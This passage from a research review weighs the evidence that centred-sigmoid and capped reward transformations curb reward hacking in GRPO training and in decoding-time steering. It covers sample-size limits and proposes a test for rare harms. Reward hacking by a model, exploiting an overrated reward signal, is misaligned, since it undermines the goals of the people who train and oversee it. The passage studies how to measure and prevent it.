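These results are little evidence for or against the centred sigmoid, because the test could hardly have shown an effect. The mathematics reward was either 0 or 1. When a group has only two distinct rewards, GRPO's normalization fixes both values, so any increasing transformation leaves the scores unchanged. If the reference was the same for the whole group, the centred sigmoid should therefore have had no effect, and the differences of up to half a point are noise.

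The dialogue rewards came from ArmoRM and averaged 0.051 before training and 0.084 after training with the raw reward. If training used this scale, the sigmoid was nearly linear over the relevant range. GRPO's normalization cancels linear changes, so the sigmoid would have had little effect on training. The small gains could also easily be noise.

Zhou and colleagues also flipped 5% of the mathematics rewards, and the smaller model's accuracy fell to 37.0 with the raw reward and 36.6 with the centred sigmoid. Bounding the reward can't help here, since a flipped reward is still 0 or 1.

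In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume the scores are correct and look for the reward between 0 and B whose tilt has the highest average true score. They prove that this reward is a step function, giving 0 below a threshold and B above it. The threshold equals the average true score of the resulting policy, so it depends on the prompt. In practice, they replace the step with a steep sigmoid centred on an estimate of the threshold.

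They tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models by steering the choice of each token at decoding time, without training the models. Tight caps on the reward prevented hacking when the steering was strong, but a simple cap also removed useful distinctions between good answers. With one of the two decoding methods, the simple cap lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, while their own function raised it to 3.37. The same reward model steered the decoding and gave these scores, so the win rates from a GPT-4 judge are better evidence. By that measure, their function won or tied in 59% to 76% of comparisons with the alternatives. They leave the effect on training to future work.

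These results don't establish how transformed rewards behave at large scale. The largest model that Fu and colleagues trained had 9 billion parameters, and the more recent tests either used smaller models or didn't train the models they evaluated.

### Average quality and rare harm

All these experiments measure average quality, mostly as a win rate, and none measures how often a rare harm occurs before and after training. Fu and colleagues tested on 256 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answer to any of them, that would show only that its average harm rate was probably below about 1.2%.

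The experiments suggest that the centred sigmoid succeeds because it steadies the critic and weakens incentives at the top of the reward scale, which delays the collapse. The harm bound also can't explain this success, because it rules out nothing at β = 0.005.

Short training runs may not sample the harms the guarantee covers. Sampling one response to each of 33,000 prompts has a 3% chance of producing a one-in-a-million harm, while a run with 100 million samples would produce it about 100 times.

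Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the guarantee when they counted shortcuts and found that a transformed reward reduced specific unwanted behaviours. But the behaviours they counted, such as list formatting and advice to see a doctor, are common enough to notice in ordinary samples, so the result doesn't show what happens to rare ones. A proper test could use a harmless marker behaviour that the base policy shows once in 1,000 responses and that the reward model strongly overrates. A sample of 100,000 responses would contain about 100 cases before training, which is enough to detect even a 50% increase afterwards.
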